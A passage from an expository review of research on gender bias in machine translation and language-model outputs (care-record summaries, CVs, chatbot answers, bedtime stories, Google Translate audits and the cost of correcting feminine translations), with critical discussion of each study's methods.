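| Shared encoder and decoder | 51.7% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 35.4% |
| Encoder and decoder per language | 65.5% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 32.1% |

In German and Spanish, separate encoders and decoders beat shared ones by 13 points, although the two systems had almost identical BLEU scores. Russian was the exception. The separate system made fewer errors in Spanish but stereotyped more, with a gap of 21.5 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 6.8 in the shared system. Gete and Etchegoyhen saw a similar pattern in German when they added context.

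The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the team left Russian out of the training text, separate encoders and decoders led by only 0.3 to 2.5 points. Adding Russian raised the separate system's German accuracy from 56.3% to 65.5%, though the German text was the same. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap, because Costa-jussà and colleagues report one figure per system, whereas Renduchintala and colleagues averaged three runs.

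To explain the advantage, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained probes on the encoder's vectors for "the" and for the occupation. The probes predicted gender more accurately with separate encoders. The shared system's cross-attention was also usually concentrated on fewer English words, which the team takes to mean that it uses less context. But the bilingual German model, one of the most accurate, also had concentrated attention in its second decoder layer. The team argues that this model's vector for "the" already contained the gender, so concentrating on that word helped. That is plausible, but if both broad and narrow attention can help, attention alone does little to explain why some models are more accurate.

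The comparison also doesn't establish whether sharing itself caused the loss of gender information. A shared network has to fit every language into one encoder and one decoder, while the other system has a full set of parameters for each language. Training a larger shared network on the same text would show whether the information was lost because the languages share parameters or because the network has too few of them.

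## Tests on summaries, captions, dialogue and stories

To test summaries and stories for gender bias, researchers give a model two requests that differ only in a person's gender and compare the texts it writes. A summary of a patient's notes or a story for a child has no single right answer, so they cannot score it as they would a translation, which is wrong if it makes the doctor in "The doctor finished her shift" a man. The comparison extends the minimal pairs of translation research from one noun to a whole text.

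### Comparing two texts

The standard behind this method comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with predictions that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. A prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had only their gender, or another protected characteristic, been different. For a model that writes text, this means that

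P(text | a woman, same details) = P(text | a man, same details)

for every possible text. Nobody can check them all, so researchers generate many texts and compare particular properties.

These tests need many outputs because models usually choose words partly at random, so even two summaries of the same notes would differ. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for 5 "ECE" projects. ChatGPT sometimes suggested projects in early childhood education and sometimes in electrical engineering, in proportions that depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the difference between the names disappeared.

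Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative the wording is. Regard, which Sheng, Chang and colleagues introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), scores how favourably a text presents a person. The two scores can differ. "The thief was delighted with his haul" has positive wording but does not present the thief favourably. Other studies count individual words, or words from lists that represent a theme such as physical health. Some have people or another model compare the texts.

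All these measures assume that the two inputs differ only in gender. Changing a name is easy, but changing the gender throughout a document is laborious, and chatbots make mistakes when they do it. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that swaps the gendered words in novels, gives the example of a sentence about a dog and a Finnish woman who cooked the narrator's breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but left the cook a woman. Such errors would put a stereotype into the test material.

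### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real records from a London local authority, in which social workers had described each older person's needs. Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

Llama 3 then wrote a gender-swapped version of each portrait. Rickman discarded pairs that differed in the number of sentences or of words per sentence, which left 617 people with an average age of 82.5. This check catches added and missing words, but it could miss a gendered word that Llama 3 failed to swap.

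Four models summarised both versions of all 617 portraits at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. BART and T5, both from 2019, are encoder-decoder models. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion), both from 2024, are decoder-only models.

Before scoring the summaries, Rickman tried three sentiment tools on the portraits. One, based on the DistilBERT model, gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same portrait. Rickman rejected it because any difference it found in the summaries could have come from the tool itself. The other two passed. One scores regard, and the other, SiEBERT, labels each sentence positive or negative.

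In the table, both scores run from 0 to 1, and a plus sign means the summaries of women were more positive. The last column counts the individual words a model used significantly more often for one gender.

| Model | Regard, women minus men | SiEBERT, women minus men | Physical health words, women | Physical health words, men | Words used unequally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.004 | +0.009 | 6,735 | 6,734 | 21 |
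| T5 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 0 |
| Gemma | +0.007 | +0.042 | 14,391 | 15,065 | 34 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma wrote more positively about women, which is a disadvantage in this setting because local authorities allocate care according to need. It used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women.

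Gemma generated two summaries of an 84-year-old who lives alone, from notes that differed only in the person's gender. The man's summary described "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, where the woman's referred to "health complications".

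Many of Gemma's 34 words reflect how often it began a woman's summary with "The text describes", where a man's summary began with the man. "Text" occurs 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, and "describe", "mention" and "discuss" are also more common for women. This matters because a sentence about the text replaces one about the person. A man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's said only that the text describes her situation and healthcare needs.

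Summaries about men were more concrete in general, not only in ways that made their needs sound greater. Gemma used "unable" more often for men than for women (373 times against 276), but it also used "able" more often for men (848 against 689).

Gemma more likely omitted women's diagnoses than invented men's. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the notes, 11 of them about women.

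BART and T5 showed smaller and less consistent differences. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and T5 mentioned gardening 25 times, always for men. Both models also wrote far fewer health words than the newer ones, so a difference of the same relative size is harder to detect.

A rare difference can still matter to the person concerned. In one summary, BART added that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's version. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, but these counts are too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

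The sentiment scores are the weakest part of the evidence. Regard and SiEBERT correlated at only 0.09, and as the summaries got longer, one score rose while the other fell. The word counts are easier to interpret, but the tests on themes overstate the certainty of their results because they treat every word as independent, even though each portrait produced six summaries per model and gender. For individual words, Rickman also required a significant result in a regression that took the source document into account. About 400 synthetic case notes produced a similar pattern, with differences in Gemma and none in Llama 3.

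Architecture does not explain these results, since one of the two decoder-only models treated men and women most alike and the other least alike. The results also do not show that Llama 3 is free of gender bias in other uses. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when summarising material from Wikipedia.

Rickman argues that such summaries could lead to allocational harm if care managers judge a woman's needs to be less urgent than those of an otherwise identical man. The study did not observe care decisions, and an in-person visit may correct a first impression. A direct test would give care managers the two versions and compare how much care they allocate.

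### Captions and conversation

In image captioning, the encoder processes a picture and the decoder describes it. Researchers cannot easily change the gender of a person in a photograph without changing anything else, so in *Women Also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) covered up the person instead. They argued that a model should then assign equal probability to "man" and "woman", and trained one to do so.

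Captioning models of the time often inferred a person's gender from the scene, much as translation models infer it from an occupation. For example, they wrote "man" for a woman at a desk with a computer. The same shortcut also produces correct captions, since a model that writes "man" for every snowboarder is right about all the men. Most ordinary pictures match the stereotype, so accuracy on them can hide the problem.

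A dialogue model's reply may not mention the person, so researchers compare the tone and topics of its replies. In *Does Gender Matter?* (2020), Liu, Dacon and colleagues swapped the gendered words in messages to dialogue models and found significant differences in the replies. In *Queens Are Powerful Too* (2020), Dinan, Fan and colleagues compared six dialogue datasets and focused on the most skewed, which came from a fantasy adventure game. They found that models trained on such dialogue amplified its gender bias.

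### Letters and CVs

Sheng and colleagues (2019) gave language models openings such as "The woman worked as" and rated the continuations for regard. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied reference letters, which people do ask chatbots to write. Their title summarises the pattern they found: *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"*.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write CVs in June 2024. They used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. The model wrote 20 CVs for each name in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in total.

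The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Compared with the applicants in CVs written without a name, the women were younger and the men older. When the researchers let the model choose the applicant's name and gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years. American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the gap does not reflect the workforce.

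The same model then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher than younger ones, and older men scored highest. But young women scored above young men, so the bias does not always favour men.

These effects are very small. Each year of age added about 0.04 points to a score, so the 1.6-year gap between women and men would change it by less than a tenth of a point. A difference this small matters only if an employer ranks many applicants whose scores are nearly equal.

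The scoring stage also does not isolate the effect of gender, because the CVs differed in content as well as in name. Scoring each CV twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the experience the model had generated.

### The user's own name

ChatGPT can store a user's first name and use it in later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the name affects the answers. They took the first messages of real chats and sorted many of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. They then had six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answer the same message for users with different names.

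Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the answers. At first they told it which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, and it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they had switched the labels. They then hid the labels and asked it to decide which assignment, if any, would be stereotypical. Their measure is

net rate = P(stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

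Advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor counts as a stereotype, and the opposite advice counts as a reverse stereotype. If the name had no influence, stereotypes and reverse stereotypes would be equally common, so the net rate would be zero.

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The five newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so chance does not explain the results. The team found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

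Training after the initial stage lowered the rates. When the team tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher.

In GPT-4o mini, the rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. ChatGPT introduces custom instructions to the model with a message that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the lower rate.

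To check GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes, the researchers asked people to rate 50 pairs of answers, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. The researchers chose pairs that covered the whole range of scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. Ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival company's model, matched the human ratings almost as well (0.85), so the result does not depend on OpenAI judging its own models.

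Some differences are not clearly harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, notes that users with female-sounding names more often received stories with female protagonists, which some may welcome. The difference was slight. When GPT-4o was asked which of two stories more often used female pronouns for the main character, it chose the one for the female-sounding name 52.7% of the time, with ties counted as half.

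A test based on names also misses any bias that depends on what users write about or how they write, because it uses the same request for every name. Women and men may send different requests.

In its safety report for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI describes a harder version of the test. It uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias, and GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI divides the result by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary requests.

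This choice of prompts makes it difficult to compare model generations. Some prompts will have produced stereotypes in GPT-4o mini partly by chance and would do so less often in any other model. A newer model may also have weaknesses that the prompts do not cover.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Story writing had the highest rates of stereotyping in OpenAI's study, and newer models still write differently for girls and boys. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for short bedtime stories for "my daughter" or "my son". They also varied the storyteller, such as a mother or an uncle, and the family's country of origin. They had 62,873 stories after removing refusals and failed outputs.

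It counted words from existing psychological dictionaries. Agency words concern goals and achievement, while communion words concern warmth and relationships. For each category the team calculated

G = log(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

and adjusted it for model, country and storyteller. The table gives the rates per 1,000 words and the adjusted difference as a percentage.

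| Type of word | Daughters | Sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |

A parent could not notice these differences in a single story. Sons got about 5.2 agency words per 150 words of story, and daughters got 4.8. Career words were more than twice as common for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 career words.

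In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the ratio of agency to communion words was higher for sons than for daughters, by 16% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at about 49%, and Mistral 7B the smallest, at about 3%, which could be due to chance. The older GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for daughters as for sons, but more communion words for daughters. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the result for Sonnet 4.6 shows that the pattern persisted after the early chatbots.

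It is less certain that readers would see the same pattern. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed with one another. Their ratings of communion correlated with the word counts at 0.67, but the correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) could not be distinguished from zero. The counts therefore show a difference in vocabulary, but not that the heroes of the stories for sons act more boldly or solve more problems.

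Another model, GPT Astra-6, could not replace the human readers because its ratings of the same pairs agreed only weakly with theirs (0.18 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The counts also cover the whole story and every character in it. If models write more heroines for daughters, as OpenAI's study suggests, some of the difference may come from how they describe girls rather than from how they adapt a story to suit a daughter. Requests that fix the hero's gender and vary only the listener's would separate these explanations.

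Muthukumarana and colleagues looked for a cause inside Llama-3.2-3B. Probes could easily detect the child's gender in the model's vectors, but replacing the vector at the end of the request with one from a request about a child of the other gender had no reliable effect on agency or communion words. As in the French-to-English translator, information that a probe can detect may not affect the text, at least when changed at the places the researchers tested.

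### Stories with mostly women

Some story tests leave the character's gender open and count how often the model chooses each gender. Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 with 60 descriptions that state the person's gender and 30 that do not. When the gender was open, later training shifted OLMo 3 towards female characters, and Qwen2.5-7B also wrote mostly about women.

According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, earlier work by Spillner found that ChatGPT's stories over-represented women in stereotypically female fields and in some stereotypically male ones. A masculine default like the one seen in translation cannot produce this result. *Neutrality Bites* suggests that developers' efforts to avoid bias may be responsible, and the rise during OLMo 3's later training fits that explanation.

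Chat training cannot explain every such result. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested Apertus-8B-Base, a model without that training, by having it complete sentences about a new graduate who "wants to become a". Women's names led to "nurse" and "teacher", and men's names to "professional" and then "soccer player". Yet "lawyer" was more likely after women's names, by about 60 to 40. Several of these figures come from only a handful of branches in the model's possible continuations, so they are better evidence that such exceptions exist than of how common they are.

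A female majority also does not remove the stereotypes, since the ranking of occupations in OLMo 3's stories stayed the same. The share of women, the differences between occupations and the descriptions of characters measure three different kinds of bias. An earlier study by Lucy and Bamman, which *Neutrality Bites* also discusses, found that GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. A model could still portray characters this way if half its scientists were women.

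## Deployed translation services and the people who use them

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the model behind a commercial translation service. They can only submit sentences and record the translations, a procedure called an audit. These audits usually test Google Translate, which already had about 200 million daily users in 2018.

### Occupations and employment figures

Prates, Avelar and Lamb tested Google Translate in April 2018 for *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018). They entered sentences such as "He/she is an engineer" in 12 languages that can leave the person's gender open, including Hungarian, Turkish and Chinese, using 1,019 occupations from American labour statistics. The English translations had "he" in 58.9% of cases, "she" in 11.8% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun.

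For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the translations used "he" in 71.6% of cases and "she" in 4.2%, compared with 49.6% and 23.3% for healthcare jobs. Translations from Finnish used "she" in 34% of cases, while those from Japanese never did. Most translations from Basque used a neutral pronoun.

Prates and colleagues argue that a translator need not use "he" and "she" equally often but should at most reflect the inequality in society. They use American employment as the benchmark. Women made up 35.9% of the workers in the average occupation, about three times the 11.8% of translated sentences that used "she". This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 11.8% is a share of all the sentences, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among sentences with "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", still less than half of 35.9%.

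The researchers also report no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the share of "she", but across the 22 occupation categories in their own tables, the two shares correlate at about 0.75. Averages for groups usually correlate more strongly than individual cases. Still, Google Translate seems to have combined a masculine default with stereotypes.

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, translated 742 occupations from Hungarian into English and chose the words more carefully than Prates and colleagues did. They left out job titles that reveal gender, such as *színésznő* ("actress"). The main example in Prates and colleagues uses *ápolónő* for "nurse", which has the same feminine ending, so "she's a nurse" is a correct translation.

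Farkas and Németh also point out that a service with one fixed translation per sentence cannot match an employment share. If 60% of the people in an occupation are women, "she" misrepresents 40% of them and "he" misrepresents 60%. They treat the smaller error as the best possible result and calculate

bias = (error of the service − smallest possible error) / smallest possible error

In this example, "she" scores zero and "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. In April 2020, Google Translate chose the pronoun of the gender with fewer workers, according to the Hungarian census, for 35% of the occupations. It did so for 67% of the occupations in which most workers were women, but only 14% of those in which most were men. The results were similar with American statistics, at 73% and 22%.

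This measure is fairer to the service, but it doesn't capture amplification. A translator that writes "he" for every occupation that is 51% men scores zero for bias, even though it has turned a 51:49 split into 100:0.

The two researchers then compared Google Translate's pronouns with public perception, using a survey in which 1,000 Hungarian adults rated how masculine or feminine 100 occupations seemed. The pronouns matched these ratings better than they matched the census, disagreeing with the ratings for 20 occupations and with the census for 30.

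### Two yardsticks compared

In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) compared the gender split in translations with both an even split and employment figures. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short English texts about 436 occupations without indicating the person's gender, then translated the texts into French and Greek with six systems. They scored the results with the measure that the Basque study later adopted, in which zero means a perfect match.

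Google Translate's scores against an even split correspond to 96% masculine forms in French and 98.5% in Greek. Claude 3.5 used the masculine about as often (94% and 96%), while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 had the lowest shares (83% and 79%). Judging by the scores against European labour statistics, men held about 51% of the jobs in France and 57% in Greece. The translations therefore show a strong masculine default against either baseline.

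The texts for each occupation included news reports, conversations and stories, but this variety rarely changed the gender the systems chose. On average, the systems used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupations, usually the masculine. Most systems made secretaries masculine in more than 80% of the French translations, although over 90% of secretaries in France were women in 2023. Nurses and midwives were among the few occupations that the systems made mostly feminine.

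Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified the gender in the translations, including its own. It was right in at least 98% of cases on a separate test set, so its errors could not explain skews this large.

The choice of benchmark matters more for a single occupation. A service that uses feminine forms for most nurses matches the workforce but departs from an even split. Employment figures can show that a skew is larger than the labour market could explain, but they are not a good target, because translations concern the people someone happens to write about rather than the workforce as a whole. Even a service that matched the figures perfectly would give some people the wrong gender where the source does not specify one.

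Neither measure works in a language where the masculine noun is the normal word for everyone. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a count in which 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms are grammatically masculine. A masculine noun is correct in Icelandic whatever the person's gender, so counting such nouns would measure the grammar rather than any bias in the service.

The masculine default appears in regional services as well as the large international ones. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* also tested three regional services, including the Basque Government's Itzuli, and all three favoured masculine forms in Spanish and French. Their gender choices matched local employment slightly less closely than Google Translate's did.

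### Real sentences and other stereotypes

These audits use purpose-written sentences about occupations the researchers chose. Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, looked for problems in real text instead. From 29,330 sentences in a Reddit careers forum, they kept 4,016 that mention one person without showing their gender. They then used the language model BERT to generate up to ten other words for that person. For a question about the chances of becoming a counselor, these included "nurse".

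The researchers used Google Translate to translate both versions of each sentence into French, German, Spanish and Russian, and a program flagged the pairs in which the person's gender differed. In French, the counselor became the masculine *conseiller* and the nurse became the feminine *infirmière*. The method also found words missing from researchers' usual lists, such as "fighter", which became masculine where "nurse" became feminine.

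The program flagged between 592 and 1,012 of 40,160 pairs, depending on the language, and human reviewers accepted only a tenth to a third of the flagged pairs. Many false alarms came from nouns with a fixed gender, such as the French *victime*, which is feminine even when it refers to a man.

The service may have had considerable bias despite the small number of flagged pairs, because a pair passes the test if both people become masculine. The method therefore finds stereotypes but misses the masculine default. Among the unflagged French pairs, "manager" was masculine 685 times and feminine once.

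Stereotypes also concern character and behaviour. Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023), in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, worked with gender experts to define 16 stereotypes, and professional translators wrote sentences to illustrate them. Nearly all the sentences were in the first person, such as "I am emotional", and the final set has 3,565. In Slovak, this becomes *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. The team tested Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and NLLB-200 in up to nine Slavic languages, which gave 32 combinations of system and language. They calculated

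stereotype rate = pₘ − p_f

masculine rate = (pₘ + p_f) / 2

where pₘ is the share of masculine translations for sentences about male stereotypes, and p_f the share for sentences about female ones. The stereotype rate was above zero in all 32 combinations. Statements about beauty were the most feminine category in 31 of them, while leadership and professionalism were the most masculine. Amazon Translate generally had the highest masculine rate, mostly above 0.8, followed by Google Translate.

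Systems with a lower masculine rate had a higher stereotype rate, which the team describes as a trade-off. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the masculine rate is 0.9, p_f must be at least 0.8 because pₘ cannot exceed 1, so the stereotype rate is at most 0.2. A service that uses the masculine for nearly everyone must therefore have a low stereotype rate, and that low rate is not evidence that its model has learned fewer stereotypes.

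The source leaves the gender open in all these tests, but *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) used German sentences whose grammar clearly marks it. It tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate, DeepL and SYSTRAN, and still found gender bias in most of them. When a service uses a masculine form for a woman in such a sentence, it contradicts the source, so the error can be identified without an outside standard.

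### What the companies changed

In November 2018, news media reported that Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, would no longer suggest gendered pronouns. The trade publication Slator quotes the product manager, Paul Lambert, as saying that "not all 'screw-ups' are equal". A writing aid can leave out the pronoun because the user supplies it, but a translation service has to deliver a complete sentence.

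On 6 December 2018, Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the service would offer both feminine and masculine translations for some gender-neutral queries. At first, the feature covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. The press had covered an audit by Prates and colleagues three months earlier, but Prates and colleagues say they do not know whether the audit influenced Google's decision.

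Google Translate's first system detected gender-neutral queries and then generated feminine and masculine translations separately. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that this system failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries, often because the two differed in more than gender. Its replacement translates the sentence once and checks whether the translation added a gender. If so, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender, and the service shows both versions if they differ only in gender.

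The rewriting model is a small encoder-decoder network. Google trained it on pairs of English sentences that a program made by swapping pronouns. Some swaps are ambiguous because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so Google used a language model to select the more natural version.

Google measured bias reduction as the relative fall in how often the service chose a gender that the source did not state, so a fall from 90% to 45% would be a reduction of 50%. Johnson reports a reduction of at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English, and says that the reduction for Turkish rose from 60% to 95%. When the service showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. These results cover only the translations users see. The translation model itself can still produce "he" as often as before, because the rewriting happens after it has finished.

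The feature also covered only some uses. In August 2020, Farkas and Németh found that Google Translate offered both feminine and masculine translations for a single Hungarian sentence, but only one translation for several sentences or a whole document. Eva Vanmassenhove, who had studied speaker gender in the European Parliament's proceedings, told Slator that translating from English was harder. After the 2018 change, "I am a nurse" still became feminine in French and Spanish, and "I am a surgeon" masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" was feminine.

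According to Google's help page in June 2026, Google Translate still offered both masculine and feminine translations only for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feature didn't work with all of Google Translate's options. These limits may explain why, in February 2025, two Finnish sentences were translated as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Google had offered both versions of a single Finnish sentence since 2020, but this query contained two sentences.

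Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that some other commercial systems also generate gendered alternatives. Longer texts are difficult for this approach because the number of versions doubles with each person of unknown gender. The researchers give the example of a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner who enter a bar. A complete set of Greek translations would have 64 versions. Google Translate gave one, in which the doctor, the CEO and the plumber were men and the other three were women.

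A service could instead tell users when it has guessed a person's gender. In February 2026, Google added alternative translations based on Gemini, its family of large language models, with advice on when to use each. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) presents them as help with tone and idioms. A service could use the same kind of note to tell users that the source does not specify the doctor's gender.

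Audits and screenshots can give different impressions of the same service. Prates and colleagues and the Basque team used the interface Google provides for other software, and Farkas and Németh used document translation. They recorded one translation for each sentence, even where a visitor to the website might have seen two. Their results are still relevant to people who translate documents or use an app that relies on Google's service.

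### The cost of correcting a translation

*What the Harm?* measured the burden such translations place on the people who correct them. Savoldi and colleagues imagined someone who translates a text about themselves, such as a biography, and needs every reference to them in the right gender. Most of the 88 participants were professional translators, and 14 were high-school students in Italy. They corrected Google Translate's translations from English without knowing the study's purpose.

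The sentences fell into three groups. The first came from Wikipedia biographies, and English words such as "she" or "he" showed the person's gender. The second also came from biographies but contained no gender cue, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". The third consisted of first-person sentences from TED talks, also without a gender cue.

For each set of 250 sentences, the participants produced 250 feminine and 250 masculine versions. Every participant produced some of each, but nobody corrected the same sentence in both genders, because the second attempt would have been easier. The researchers asked for essential corrections only. The software recorded the time, and the researchers counted the edits per 100 words.

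| Target language and sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies with a cue | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, first person, no cue | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, biographies, no cue | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, biographies, no cue | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
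| German, biographies, no cue | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, biographies, no cue (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

The feminine versions took longer and needed more edits in every row, and all the differences were statistically significant. On average, they took about twice as long (2 h 27 min against 1 h 8 min) and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The article's summary gives four times as many edits, which is higher than its averages support. Participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences for the feminine versions and 64 for the masculine.

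The difference was smaller when the English gave a clear gender cue, but the feminine versions of those sentences still took 36% more time and 58% more edits, so Google Translate had used masculine forms for some women whom the source called "she".

The gap widened among the students, as Savoldi and colleagues say, but only in relative terms. The students needed 98 extra minutes for the feminine versions, and the professionals needed 101 for the same sentences. The students made fewer corrections unrelated to gender, so they finished the masculine task faster, and a similar amount of extra time was a larger proportional increase. The students' results are still useful because almost all their edits concerned gender.

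The recorded times probably exaggerate the relative difference. Savoldi and colleagues counted no time for sentences that needed no correction, although someone had to read them. For the Italian biographies without a cue, the professionals left 180 masculine sentences unchanged and only 7 feminine ones. If reading each took ten seconds, the masculine total would rise from 57 to 87 minutes and the feminine total from 158 to 159. The feminine versions would then take 1.8 times as long as the masculine ones, instead of 2.8 times. Leaving out reading time does not affect the counts of edits.

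### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost in euros for the professionals' Italian translations. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per word and a text of 5,629 words, the average length of the three sets. Under one common scheme, the price depends on how much the translator changes. A text with fewer than 10 edits per 100 words costs 35% of the full rate, and one with 10 to 20 costs 40%. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits and the masculine ones 4.6, which gives

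feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 ≈ €203

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 ≈ €177

The customer would pay about €25 more for the feminine text. This result depends heavily on the threshold, because 10.9 is only just above 10. If each set were a separate order, two of the three would have fewer than 10 edits per 100 words in both genders, so their masculine and feminine versions would cost the same.

Under another common scheme, the translator gets a fixed price per word. Both versions then cost €177, and the translator does the extra work unpaid. The extra time and edits are measurements, but the €25 illustrates how a price list might convert them into money.

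### How poorly automatic scores predicted the effort

Savoldi and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores reflect this burden, which would spare researchers from recruiting people. They compared each Google translation with a feminine and a masculine reference translation, and used the difference between the two BLEU scores as the automatic measure of bias. Across the sentences, this measure correlated at only −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time. A negative sign is expected because a higher BLEU score means a better translation, but a correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The differences in edits and time correlated with each other at 0.54.

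The weak link with time is understandable, because small changes to a sentence can be slow to make. The weak link with edits is more surprising, because both measures depend on which words differ.

Some automatic tests may still be informative despite this result. BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, and the researchers did not compare the effort with a score such as accuracy on WinoMT, which checks the gender of one noun. They also tested only one translation service. A score that fails to predict which sentences take the most work could still identify which of two services causes less work.

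### How strong the evidence is for each kind of harm

Studies of the people affected are rare. Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of language-technology research in April 2024 and found 105 papers on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people in measuring bias. In 18 of those, participants, often expert linguists, judged the quality of translations. Five papers surveyed potential users, and one brought different groups together to discuss what fair translation should be.

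The evidence is strongest for the extra work of correcting feminine forms, which is an allocational harm. The experiment varied the required gender and directly measured the extra work, in three languages and with two kinds of participants. How much time women lose in everyday use is less certain. Every sentence in the study required a gendered word. Biographies and CVs often need such words, but many other texts have few. The participants also knew which gender they had to produce and could read both languages. A woman who cannot read the target language may spend no extra time and send out a text that misgenders her.

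Many audits have also documented misgendering, in which a translation contradicts a clear cue to the person's gender. They cannot provide a rate for ordinary use, because researchers chose the sentences. The Reddit study comes closest to real text, but it excluded sentences that state the person's gender. Figures such as the 96% masculine forms in French describe a skew in ambiguous sentences, not the share of women whom the service misgenders.

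Effects on beliefs and opportunities are mostly inferred. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues write that biased translations shape how people see gender roles and thereby influence hiring, career aspirations and wages, but their experiment measures only the translations. Vanmassenhove gave Slator a plausible but hypothetical example in which a search engine or a program that selects job candidates translates text internally. If the translation turns a neutral job title into a masculine one, the program might overlook qualified women. The study of care summaries also does not examine decisions about care.

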